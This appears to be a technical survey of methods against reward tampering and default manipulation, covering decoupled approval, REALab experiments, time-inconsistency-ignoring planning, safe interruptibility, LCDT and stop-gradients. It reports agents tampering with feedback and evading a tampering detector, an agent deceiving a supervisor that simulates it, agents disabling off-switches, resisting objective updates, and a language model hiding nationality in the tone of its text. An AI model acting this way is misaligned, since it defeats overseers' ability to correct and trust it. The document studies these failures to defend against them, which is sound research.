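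Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and accept that they violate the assumption behind the proof. They suggest that a weaker guarantee might still hold if the agent is unlikely enough to choose them. The threshold for this probability is the gap in true approval divided by the size of the boost. With a boost of 50 instead of 5, the threshold is 2%. An agent that explores by picking one of the two actions at random one time in twenty exceeds this threshold through exploration alone, because it tampers 2.5% of the time.

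Even when tampering corrupts the feedback on all queries in the same way, whether decoupled approval works depends on the form of the corruption. Suppose the agent tampers with probability p. If tampering overwrites all feedback with a constant, the agent learns nothing from the steps on which it tampers, and the honest action's lead shrinks from 1 to 1 − p but doesn't reverse. If tampering flips the sign of all feedback, the honest action averages 1 − 2p and tampering averages 0, so the honest action falls behind once p exceeds one half.

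### The correction that Q-learning needs

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the feedback for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Each new piece of feedback moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d.$$

Independent draws aren't enough here, because both come from a policy that changes during training. In the example with the common offset of 5, the agent might tamper 90% of the time in an early phase and 10% of the time in a later phase of equal length.

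| Phase | Average feedback about honest | Average feedback about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.5 (10% of queries) | 4.5 (90% of queries) |
| Late | 1.5 (90% of queries) | 0.5 (10% of queries) |
| Both phases pooled | 1.9 | 4.1 |

The honest action scores 1 higher than tampering within each phase but 2.2 lower in the pooled data. This happens because most queries about tampering came from the phase in which the agent was also tampering, which inflated all its feedback. The policy is a confounder here because it influences both which action the agent takes and which action it queries, even though neither draw affects the other.

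In a small simulation of this kind, with an offset of 10, Uesato and colleagues found that the confounding kept an agent tampering. While tampering has the higher estimate, the agent rarely asks for feedback on the honest action, so the honest estimate rises slowly. When it eventually exceeds the tampering estimate, the agent switches to honest actions and the offset disappears. The honest estimate then falls sharply, and tampering again has the higher estimate.

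The remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the step size by the probability of the query:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_0}{M(s)\,\pi(k \mid s)},$$

where M(s) counts the visits to state s. A rare query now moves its estimate further, which makes up for its rarity. If the two phases in the table had equal weight for each action, the averages would be 3.5 for honest and 2.5 for tampering, and the gap of 1 would be back. The algorithm also has to keep asking about every action at some minimum rate, or the correction could make single steps too large. Under these conditions, and with a separate estimate for each action in each of finitely many states, the differences between estimates converge to the differences in true approval. Policy gradients need no extra correction, because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π.

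In 100 runs of the simulation from random starting estimates, decoupled Q-learning with the correction favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary Q-learning on approval did so in none.

### Asking what the fallback should be

Nobody seems to have applied decoupled approval to a learned default, but the adaptation is fairly simple. The designer draws a candidate routine from the current default, independently of what the agent just did. The supervisor rates the routine as a fallback for the current state, and the learning rule updates the default using only that rating.

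In the running example, the supervisor rates careful work at 3 and sloppy work at 1, whatever the agent did in period 1. The default is therefore careful work, and the agent gains nothing by being sloppy. A frozen default has the same effect, but this one can still change when new equipment arrives. If the agent's sloppiness puts the supervisor in a bad mood and every rating drops by 1, careful work still ranks above sloppy work.

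But there are now two learners, and decoupling protects only the default. Under model A, the agent still gains 6 if its default becomes sloppy. Suppose seeing sloppy work makes the supervisor more tolerant of it, so that the rating of sloppy work rises by more than 2 while the rating of careful work stays at 3. Then the agent again benefits from doing sloppy work in period 1. In the two-action example, a self-aggrandizing action had to be common before training favoured it. Here the agent's objective gives it a reason to make sloppy work common, so a low starting probability is much less reassuring.

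The agent still has some influence over which questions the supervisor is asked, because the supervisor rates fallbacks only in states the agent visits. If the agent disorganizes the workshop so that careful work is worth 1, an honest supervisor will rate it at 1. Asking about randomly chosen states would remove this influence, but many of the questions would be about situations that rarely arise.

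A default-learning rule that averages a year of ratings needs the same correction as Q-learning, since the agent's habits and the mix of candidates may have changed together over the year. If the default almost never suggests a routine, the supervisor will almost never rate it. The designer can therefore draw candidates from a broader distribution, provided the draw doesn't depend on the agent's latest action and the update accounts for the changed probabilities.

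The supervisor could also name the best fallback instead of rating candidates. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent of this type, which learns by imitating what a demonstrator would do in its current state. It ignored opportunities to tamper. But Uesato and colleagues found that imitation agents got only about half or a quarter of their usual return when they could disturb the channel that carried the demonstrations. Random actions often shifted the channel's readings by a constant for the rest of an episode. A constant shift doesn't change how scores rank, but it turns the number for one action into the number for another, so ratings are safer than demonstrations against this kind of corruption.

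### Gathering apples in REALab

REALab is a simulated 3D world with no secure channel for feedback. The distance between two blocks on the floor gives the current feedback value, and the agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode.

Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiment on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The supervisor was a neural network trained beforehand on secure rewards, and it did not specifically penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback written to the blocks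 ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback read from them.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
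| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The decoupled policy gradient matched it. But most of the drop from 78% came from the change to approval, before any decoupling. The approval agents threw or carried blocks they met on the way to apples but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then removed a further 12 to 14 percentage points.

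These results date from 2020 and average only two training runs (seeds) per agent. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20% over three seeds. The advantage of decoupling is large by comparison. Decoupled Q-learning still tampered in 12% of episodes, and the reason is less clear. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the correction works less well with neural networks than with a table of separate estimates, while Shah thinks the 12% could be noise.

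The experiment also fell outside the proof, which assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback about every action. Moving blocks around doesn't necessarily do that. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling worked anyway because self-aggrandizing actions were rare, but they didn't establish this. In a separate test on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments that did satisfy the assumption, the decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, compared with 35% of them without decoupling.

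The tampering detector's results are a warning about relying on detection instead of removing the incentive to manipulate. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that hadn't trained against it. When Uesato and colleagues used it as a penalty in training, the agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

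On a second task, Seek-Avoid, the supervisor had learned to avoid tampering. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68% of episodes, but the approval agents tampered in only 1%, even without decoupling. This left almost no tampering for decoupling to prevent, so the task provides little evidence about its value. The result suggests that decoupling may matter less when the supervisor recognises tampering.

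### What the supervisor has to get right

The proof concerns approval, which is a reliable guide only if the supervisor can foresee the consequences of an action. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough that the action with the highest approval is also the best in the long run. They designed their simulated supervisor to meet this condition. A person would find it harder to meet, especially with decoupling, because the agent usually didn't take the action being judged and the person has to imagine what would have happened.

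Shah considers this a fairly weak demand for tampering. If the assistant asks about overwriting the satisfaction file, the supervisor only has to notice that this wouldn't help the user. They don't have to recognise it as tampering, because unenthusiastic approval is enough to keep training from reinforcing it.

That seems right for crude tampering but less convincing for subtle plans. In an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, Filan (2025) repeats Richard Ngo's objection that a supervisor judges an action by imagining its consequences, and may imagine them wrongly. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its first paragraph is the start of a piece of propaganda. The supervisor might approve the paragraph because the finished book would sell well. Lindner grants that an agent can still win approval by bad means within a single step. Decoupling doesn't prevent this, because the supervisor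 misjudges the query itself, regardless of what the agent executed. The same error can affect a default. If a sloppy routine looks as tidy as a careful one, the supervisor rates both at 3, the default may become sloppy, and x passes without any manipulation.

Shah points out that the experiments reset the world after every episode, which undoes any tampering, but many real settings have no reset. If each act of tampering does little harm, it's enough that training doesn't reinforce the ones the agent stumbles on. But if a single act is unacceptable, such as rewriting the code that computes the reward, failing to reinforce it afterward doesn't undo the damage. He adds that this problem is specific to agents that learn mainly by trial and error. An agent that reasons about its options in advance might never tamper at all if it has nothing to gain.

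A permanent offset to all ratings would still cancel at every later step, but a lasting change in how the supervisor ranks the options does harm. Suppose every sloppy job the supervisor sees permanently raises the rating of sloppy work by 0.1. The careful routine starts 2 points ahead, so twenty sloppy jobs close the gap. An agent that is sloppy 1% of the time, purely through exploration, closes it after about 2,000 jobs, and from then on the default-learning rule favours sloppy work, without any learner having to aim for that result.

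Decoupled approval therefore needs a supervisor with stable standards. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. They argue that several earlier remedies, including decoupled approval, depended on stability without acknowledging it. A supervisor who gets used to what they see every day is probably not very stable in this sense, since their standards can drift without the agent trying to change them. Occasionally comparing the supervisor's ratings with those of people who have never worked with the agent would reveal the drift.

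### Language models

There seems to be no published use or test of decoupled approval itself on language models from 2025 or 2026, although the search was limited. The nearest experiment is in *MONA*, where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a variant that they call conceptually related.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In one version, another language model rated the rewritten text, and nationality had no effect on the decisions. In another version, a frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the result served as the approval. The model in training then learned to convey nationality through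 the tone of its summary, and changing an applicant's nationality changed the decision.

Because the decision-maker was frozen, the model couldn't coordinate with its later self, but its text still affected the outcome that determined its score. The experiment doesn't test decoupled approval, because the feedback concerned the text the model had actually written and not an independent query. It is still relevant to how a supervisor should rate a fallback. If the supervisor tries the fallback out and rates it by the measured results, any influence the agent has over those results will also affect the fallback. The *MONA* paper recommends approval based on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without using its actual consequences.

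Language models also make it harder to separate the query from the action. A supervisor can rate the action of pushing a block without the block being pushed, but usually has to read a persuasive message in order to rate it. The message can then influence its own rating even if the agent never sends it, which is the self-aggrandizing case again. A neutral summary written by someone else would limit this effect, but the supervisor would then be rating the summary instead of the message.

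## Planning by today's default (current-objective optimization)

The remedies so far control which data reach the default-learning rule. A designer can instead leave the data alone and change how the agent plans. In current-objective optimization, the agent judges every future state by the objective it has when it decides, so a later change to the objective doesn't directly raise a plan's score. Designs differ in whether the agent still considers how such a change would affect its later actions.

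### From self-rewriting programs to changing rewards

The idea comes from work on programs that rewrite themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after it has proved that making the change now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine measures utility with the function it already has, which Schmidhuber's later essay *2006* (2007) describes as supplied by the user. The high scores it would get on an easier goal therefore can't justify switching to that goal.

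Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply the principle to agents whose reward function can change while they work. Let Θ_t be the reward function in force at step t, S_t the state at that step, and m the last step. At step k, an ordinary agent and a current-objective agent maximise the expected values of different sums:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-objective: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

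The ordinary agent can raise its sum by making later reward functions give higher rewards, but the current-objective agent can't, because Θ_k was set before it acted.

This agent follows a different objective at each step, so it may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after its reward function changes, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour is called time-inconsistent (TI). A TI-considering agent takes these future reversals into account when it plans, and a TI-ignoring agent does not.

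### Two ways to plan for a later self

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will follow the later objective, and judges the results by today's. Its causal influence diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate player and contains this path:

$$\text{action 1} \to \text{reward function 2} \to \text{action 2} \to \text{state 3} \to \text{reward 3, as scored by reward function 1}$$

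The agent at step 1 has a reason to influence the next reward function, because that function will guide action 2. Usually its best option is to leave the function unchanged, so that action 2 serves its current objective. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems in general would want to protect their goals for this reason.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions by today's objective, but when the time comes, it follows whatever objective is then in force. In the diagram of its planning, action 2 depends on reward function 1, so no path runs from reward function 2 to anything the agent is trying to maximise. The agent therefore has no reason to protect or change reward function 2.

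In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the user stands directly below the agent's starting square, and there is a wall to the right. The user's correction would switch the reward from rocks to diamonds. The TI-considering agent goes around the user, leaves the two switches alone and gathers rocks, because it foresees that a corrected agent would stop gathering them. The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the reward function on the way, so it gathers diamonds. It gets this right only because the user was in its path, since an agent that is indifferent to correction won't seek it out.

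### What the guarantees assume

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from the same three assumptions as for counterfactual reward functions: the reward function is private (it has no direct effect on the world), state-based, and uninformative about how the world will develop. If all three hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. It needs to preserve only enough that whatever is best by the later function is also best by today's. Under the first two assumptions alone, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function.

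Each assumption can fail. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the function carries information, a TI-considering agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts. The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to do this because it plans as though it will never observe later reward functions.

### When the default is a penalty

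These results carry over fairly directly to an objective that penalizes departures from the default. Suppose the default is an old procedure worth 3 per day, a new procedure is worth 4, and the objective subtracts 2 whenever the agent departs from the default. With the old default, the agent follows the old procedure, because the new one would score only 2. The staff are considering making the new procedure the default from tomorrow. If they do, the agent would follow it and score 4.

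An ordinary agent, which scores each day by that day's default, gains 1 from the update and may try to hasten it. A TI-considering agent scores tomorrow's work by today's default. If the update happens, its later self will score 2 instead of 3 by that standard, so the agent would give up as much as 1 to stop the staff from making a legitimate update. A TI-ignoring agent plans to follow the old procedure tomorrow whatever the staff do, so it is indifferent to the update.

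The same thing happens with a KL penalty. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the rewarded response started at 1%, the learner plans two rounds ahead:

| How the learner plans in round 1 | Probability in round 1 | Probability in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each round by that round's reference | 10.5% | 24% |
| Scores both rounds by today's reference, TI-considering | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Scores both rounds by today's reference, TI-ignoring | 2.7% | 6.9% |

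The TI-considering learner holds back in round 1 to keep its successor closer to the original reference, which is welcome if the designer is worried about drift. But the same planning would make it resist a reference that the designer had improved. The TI-ignoring learner behaves exactly like a learner trained one round at a time, so the reference drifts as before.

### When the default is a filter

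With a filter, by contrast, the default isn't part of what the agent maximises. Changing the default leaves the payoffs the same, so judging the future by today's payoffs makes no difference. In the running example, project x is worth 9 under model A today and tomorrow, and only the test it has to pass can change. Whether the agent has an incentive to influence the default therefore depends on whether it takes tomorrow's test into account.

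This derivation assumes that training scores the agent by A, that today's default is careful work, and that the default-learning rule copies the agent's routine. A TI-considering agent foresees that sloppy work will lower the default and let x pass. It values sloppy work at 10 and careful work at 6, so it chooses sloppy work. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though the careful default will still apply tomorrow. It expects x to fail either way, so it values sloppy work at 1 + 3 = 4 and careful work at 6, and chooses careful work. It would make the same choice if today's default were sloppy, because it would then expect x to pass either way and would value careful work at 12 and sloppy work at 10.

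So the same kind of agent that protects a default inside its objective may loosen a default that blocks its actions. This doesn't contradict the claim that a TI-considering agent only has an incentive to preserve its objective, because a filter breaks the privacy assumption. The recorded default decides whether x goes ahead, so it directly affects the world. For the same reason, the guarantee for TI-ignoring agents doesn't automatically cover filters. The designer has to make the planner use today's default to predict the filter's verdicts tomorrow, and the result above depends on that step.

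With that step, TI-ignoring planning also handles the three-period example, in which projects x and y together made sloppy work pass the unanimity rule by 12 to 9. Both projects fail when judged against today's careful default, so sloppy work totals 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 under either model, while careful work totals 9.

The filter's verdict depends on the agent's set of models as well as on the default. If the agent could get model B dropped from the set, x would pass even when compared with careful work, for a total of 12 under A. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which an agent's reward depends on its beliefs and a change to its predictive model changes what it wants. They point out that an agent can be TI-considering about its predictive model and TI-ignoring about its reward function, or the reverse. A designer who fixes only the default in the agent's planning may therefore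 leave the agent with a reason to avoid the evidence that keeps B in the set.

### Interruptions and the choice of algorithm

TI-ignoring planning grew out of work on switching agents off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the robot gets 0. The robot learns to stay inside, although nobody intended the interruptions as a signal of which job matters more.

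In a second example, the agent's discount factor is 0.5. It can stay put for 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by moving through a state where operators interrupt it at least half the time. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them, while staying is worth 1.8, so an agent that takes interruptions into account never enters the state where operators could interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

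Some standard algorithms already do this. Q-learning and SARSA both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, but they fill in the next action differently:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the next action will be the one with the highest estimate, even if an operator is about to force a different one. SARSA uses the action actually taken, so its estimates reflect any reward lost to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that SARSA is not, though a small change makes it so.

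*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this to any setting where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. It covers two versions of SARSA, a virtual one that samples the next action from the agent's own policy and an empirical one that uses the executed action. It also covers evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep whatever raises the total reward.

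In one of their test environments, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It gets a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality for completing the task honestly, and 1 in simulation or 3 in reality for exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

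| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual SARSA never learn to allow for the supervisor, so it catches them every time. Empirical SARSA avoids the supervisor by choosing the simulation. Evolution strategies find the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the two lowest-scoring algorithms arguably the best, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Virtual SARSA ignores modifications just as Q-learning does, even though virtual SARSA learns about the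 policy it is following (on-policy) and Q-learning learns about another one (off-policy). This corrects an earlier guess that the on-policy/off-policy distinction explained how algorithms respond to modifications.

### The same algorithms with a filter

A filter that replaces a rejected project with the routine modifies the agent's actions, so these results apply to the running example. Suppose training credits rewards to the action actually executed and every action gets enough trials. Q-learning then acts as though there were no filter. It values careful work at 3 + 9 = 12 and sloppy work at 1 + 9 = 10, so it works carefully and every time proposes x, which the filter rejects. Empirical SARSA accounts for the filter and learns that careful work leads to a total of 6 and sloppy work to 10, so it favours sloppy work. Evolution strategies also favour sloppy work because its total is higher.

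The condition about enough trials may not hold here. If the filter always blocks x while the default is careful, Q-learning never sees x executed in that situation, and its estimate for x stays at the value the engineer initialised it to. If that value is below 7, careful work appears to be worth less than 10, and Q-learning becomes sloppy after all. Orseau and Armstrong face the same problem with interruptions. They let each interruption fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. For a filter, that would mean carrying out some rejected projects, which is what the designer installed it to prevent.

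The result also depends on which action the training log records. If it records the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the filter as an ordinary part of the environment and learns to get around it. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a choice open to the designer, but an engineer could make it unknowingly by changing the log format for an unrelated reason.

### Objections to TI-ignoring planning

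A TI-ignoring agent plans using a false prediction of its own behavior. If the staff have announced that they will replace the old procedure tomorrow, the agent may still spend today preparing the workshop for the old one. The same way of planning that causes this waste also keeps the agent from resisting the change. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent anticipates updates made through a learning process it can't influence, and is TI-ignoring only about changes to that process. If the process goes wrong, people can replace it with one that always returns the current objective. For defaults, this works only if the agent really can't influence the learning process, as in the counterfactual designs. An agent that anticipated the output of a rule that copies its own routine would again value sloppy work at 10.

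A TI-ignoring agent also doesn't protect its default from accidents. Suppose a faulty disk is about to corrupt the record of careful work, and the agent could prevent this by giving up 0.1. It plans as though the careful default will apply tomorrow regardless, so it has no reason to save the record. The default becomes sloppy, x passes, and if B is the true model, the agent loses 1. Langlois and Everitt found this trade-off in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off-switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA leave the off-switch alone but drink the whisky, while empirical SARSA and evolution strategies do the opposite.

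Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its objective from accidents or that people can change it. For a default, people's ability to change it usually seems more important, because the designer can protect the record by other means, such as backups, though someone has to do this because the agent won't.

Training may also remove the property. A programmer can build a false forecast into a planner, but a neural network trained on results has no such forecast built in. If training scores agents by the total they actually earn under A, a network that correctly predicts its later conduct gets 10 and a TI-ignoring one gets 6, so training favours accurate self-prediction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a hypothetical objective may constrain the training procedure. To preserve the property, the training score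 would have to use the same false forecast as the plan, as the fixed-state version of a path-specific objective does.

### An agent that ignores its influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) extends the fiction to all agents. In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best expected consequences. An LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") does the same, but first cuts the last link in every path from its decision to any other agent's decision, including its own later ones. It then assumes those decisions follow fixed probabilities that its action can't affect. It makes these cuts only when deciding, so it can still learn an accurate model of the world.

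LCDT is meant to rule out deception, which works by changing what someone else decides. In one test problem, an agent can cooperate or defect without knowing whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment, where nobody is. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. A shrewd agent would often cooperate in the hope of reaching deployment. The LCDT agent believes it can't affect the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain from cooperating and always defects. The designers therefore discover the problem during training.

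LCDT would remove some routes to baseline manipulation and leave others open. If the default comes from human demonstrators who pick up the agent's habits, the path runs through human decisions, and LCDT cuts it. But a mechanical default-learning rule and a mechanical filter aren't agents. In the running example, the LCDT agent assumes that it will propose x tomorrow with some fixed probability p and otherwise fall back on the default. Under A, careful work totals 6, and sloppy work totals

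$$1 + 9p + 1\cdot(1-p) = 2 + 8p,$$

which is higher if p is above one half. If a human reviewer ran the filter instead, the agent would treat the verdict as beyond its influence and would have no reason to be sloppy.

This is one instance of a limitation that Hubinger and Shimi admit. LCDT has to know which parts of its world model are agents. If an LCDT agent modelled a person as a collection of cells, it would be free to deceive that person. An LCDT agent also can't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking has any effect. Hubinger and Shimi hope to use such agents mainly to simulate other systems, in particular an idealised person who can consult simulated copies of themselves, since simulation doesn't require influencing anyone.

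One commenter on the post imagined an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons before a person presses one. The agent hasn't influenced which button the person presses, but it has changed what the press does. Shimi replied that the agent would have no motive to hide the rewiring. Another objection was that the agent can't carry out long projects if it assumes it will do nothing after the current step, but long-term planning returns if it assumes it will continue much as before.

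The longest exchange was about a person flying a kite. If the agent considers burning the kite, it must assume that this won't change what the person does next. It can end up 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the contradiction arises only while the agent is deciding and doesn't affect what it learns. A TI-ignoring agent with a filter has a milder version of this problem, since it can predict that the log will be full of sloppy work and that the default will still be careful.

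The critic then pointed out that an agent with such beliefs might do great harm to people for a tiny gain, or delete itself to free up disk space. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and that its designers would see this behaviour in training and could correct it. But the critic had already noted that not having a reason to hide something doesn't give an agent a reason to reveal it. If an LCDT agent did sloppy work to lower its default, someone would still have to inspect the work to find out.

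## Blocking gradients and shortening the horizon

A planner that ignores its influence on its default relies on a false forecast. Training can have much the same effect without a forecast, through the way it assigns credit. A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant when computing a training update, even though the quantity depends on the parameters being trained. Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate score.

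### What each technique removes from the update

In the two-period example, scored by model A, the slope for sloppy work was +4, the sum of a direct effect of −2 and an effect of +6 through the default. A stop-gradient on the default removes the +6 effect, leaving an update of −2, so training makes the agent more careful. The program still uses the default's real value to compute the score, so a sloppy agent would still record a total of 10. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe the stop-gradient as an operator that returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. No mathematical function does both, so they treat it as notation for a software command.

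Myopic training also gives −2, but for a different reason. It leaves out period 2, so the agent only compares 3 with 1.

The two techniques differ in which other incentives they remove. Suppose the agent can also maintain its tools in period 1, which lowers its reward by 1 in that period and raises its reward by 2 in period 2, whatever it does then.

| Training | Slope for sloppy work | Slope for maintaining the tools |
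|---|---|---|
| Full derivative | +4 | +1 |
| Stop-gradient on the default | −2 | +1 |
| Myopic | −2 | −1 |

The stop-gradient removes only the effect through the default, so the agent still learns to look after its tools, while the myopic agent lets them wear out. But myopic training doesn't help if the default responds within the same step that is being scored. Suppose a program computes the default as the average of the current batch of outputs, then penalizes each output for its distance from that average. Shifting the whole batch shifts the default too, and the immediate score already includes the benefit. A stop-gradient on the average would remove this effect from the update.

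Neither technique cuts the causal path from the routine to the default. If a one-off speed bonus made sloppy work worth 3.5 in period 1, the agent would learn to be sloppy under either technique. The default would fall, project x would pass, and the agent would lose 1 in period 2 if B were the true model.

### When there is no gradient to stop

A stop-gradient works only if training differentiates the score. REINFORCE doesn't differentiate the score, because it uses sampled actions and their scores. In the running example, the total is 10 after sloppy work and 6 after careful work, so the average slope is 10 − 6 = +4. The score is a plain number that already includes the effect through the default, so a stop-gradient can't remove that effect.

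Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about systems that predict events they can influence. Policy gradients on the total expected score would restore the influence that a stop-gradient had blocked, as would a Q-function trained on the score each prediction actually receives. An engineer who switches from differentiating a simulator to sampling from it can therefore restore the incentive even though the stop-gradient is still in the code.

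For a learner that samples, the designer has to change which scores count towards which actions. Myopic training does this by leaving out later scores. Treutlein and Hudson point out that decoupled approval does something similar, in effect putting a stop-gradient in front of the approval signal.

### Training an agent and its default together

Some algorithms train the default at the same time as the agent. Distral (2017) is a well-known example, and later work on information asymmetry in KL-regularized reinforcement learning (2019) belongs to the same family. A simple version of such a design has one objective and two sets of parameters, θ for the agent and φ for the default:

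$$J(\theta,\phi) = E_{\pi_\theta}[\,r\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi).$$

The reward doesn't depend directly on the default, so only the penalty contributes to the default's update:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = \beta\, E_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)\right].$$

This is ordinary imitation. It makes the default more likely to do whatever the agent does, whether or not the agent's behaviour is any good. With two possible responses, if the agent gives the first a probability of a and the default gives it b, the slope in b is

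$$\beta\,\frac{a-b}{b(1-b)},$$

which is positive whenever a is larger than b. The default always moves towards the agent.

The effect of a stop-gradient depends on where the engineer puts it. If it blocks the update to φ, the default is frozen. If it blocks gradients through the default only in the agent's update, and the agent and default have separate parameters, it changes nothing, because the default doesn't depend on θ within that update. The default's own update still makes it follow the agent.

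In a third case, the agent and the default are two outputs of one network with shared parameters, so each update to the agent also changes the default. A stop-gradient keeps the agent from getting credit for that change, but the default still changes.

If the agent and the default take turns training to their optimum, the result is the series of reference resets described earlier, in which ten rounds raised the probability of a response from 1% to 99.6%. The penalty is zero whenever the default has caught up with the agent, so it doesn't limit the agent in the long run.

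Sharing one default among several tasks limits this drift. Suppose ten tasks count equally and the default has no information about which task it is in. It then best matches the ten agents by averaging their policies. If one agent switches entirely to a response that none of the others use, the default gives that response a probability of only 10%, and the agent's penalty is β ln 10, or about 2.3β. If that agent had its own default, the penalty would soon fall to zero. But a shared default still picks up a habit that appears in all ten tasks as easily as separate defaults would.

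### Where repeated training settles

In many systems the default stays constant during a round of training and updates between rounds. Each round then treats the default as a constant, as a stop-gradient would. To see where the process ends up, Treutlein and Hudson use two definitions from work on performative prediction by Perdomo and colleagues (2020). They apply them to an oracle that predicts the probability p of an event. The prediction influences the world, so the actual probability becomes f(p). If S is the expected score, then

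$$\text{optimal: } p^* = \arg\max_p S(p, f(p)) \qquad\qquad \text{stable: } p^* = \arg\max_p S(p, f(p^*)).$$

A prediction is performatively optimal if it gets the highest score, including the effect of its own influence on the outcome. It is performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the world it has produced. In the running example, sloppy work is optimal under A and careful work is stable. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points, where f(p) = p and the prediction is true once the oracle has made it.

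The optimal prediction may not be true. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, showed that an oracle maximizing such a rule may misreport its beliefs even when a fixed point exists. Suppose, for example, that it predicts whether a bank will fail. The actual probability is 30% plus half of whatever the oracle predicts, because a gloomy forecast scares depositors. If the score is minus the squared error, its expected value works out to

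$$S(p, f(p)) = -0.3 + 0.1\,p.$$

The best prediction is therefore 100%, which scores −0.20, although the actual probability is then only 80%. The honest fixed point, 60%, scores −0.24. The oracle gains by exaggerating because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable.

With a stop-gradient on f(p), the slope is 2(f(p) − p), which is positive below 60% and negative above it, so training ends at 60%. If each round instead sets the prediction to the actual probability from the previous round, an oracle that starts at 0% predicts 30%, then 45%, then 52.5%, and so on towards 60%. When this process starts near a fixed point, it converges to that point if a small change in the prediction changes the actual probability by a smaller amount.

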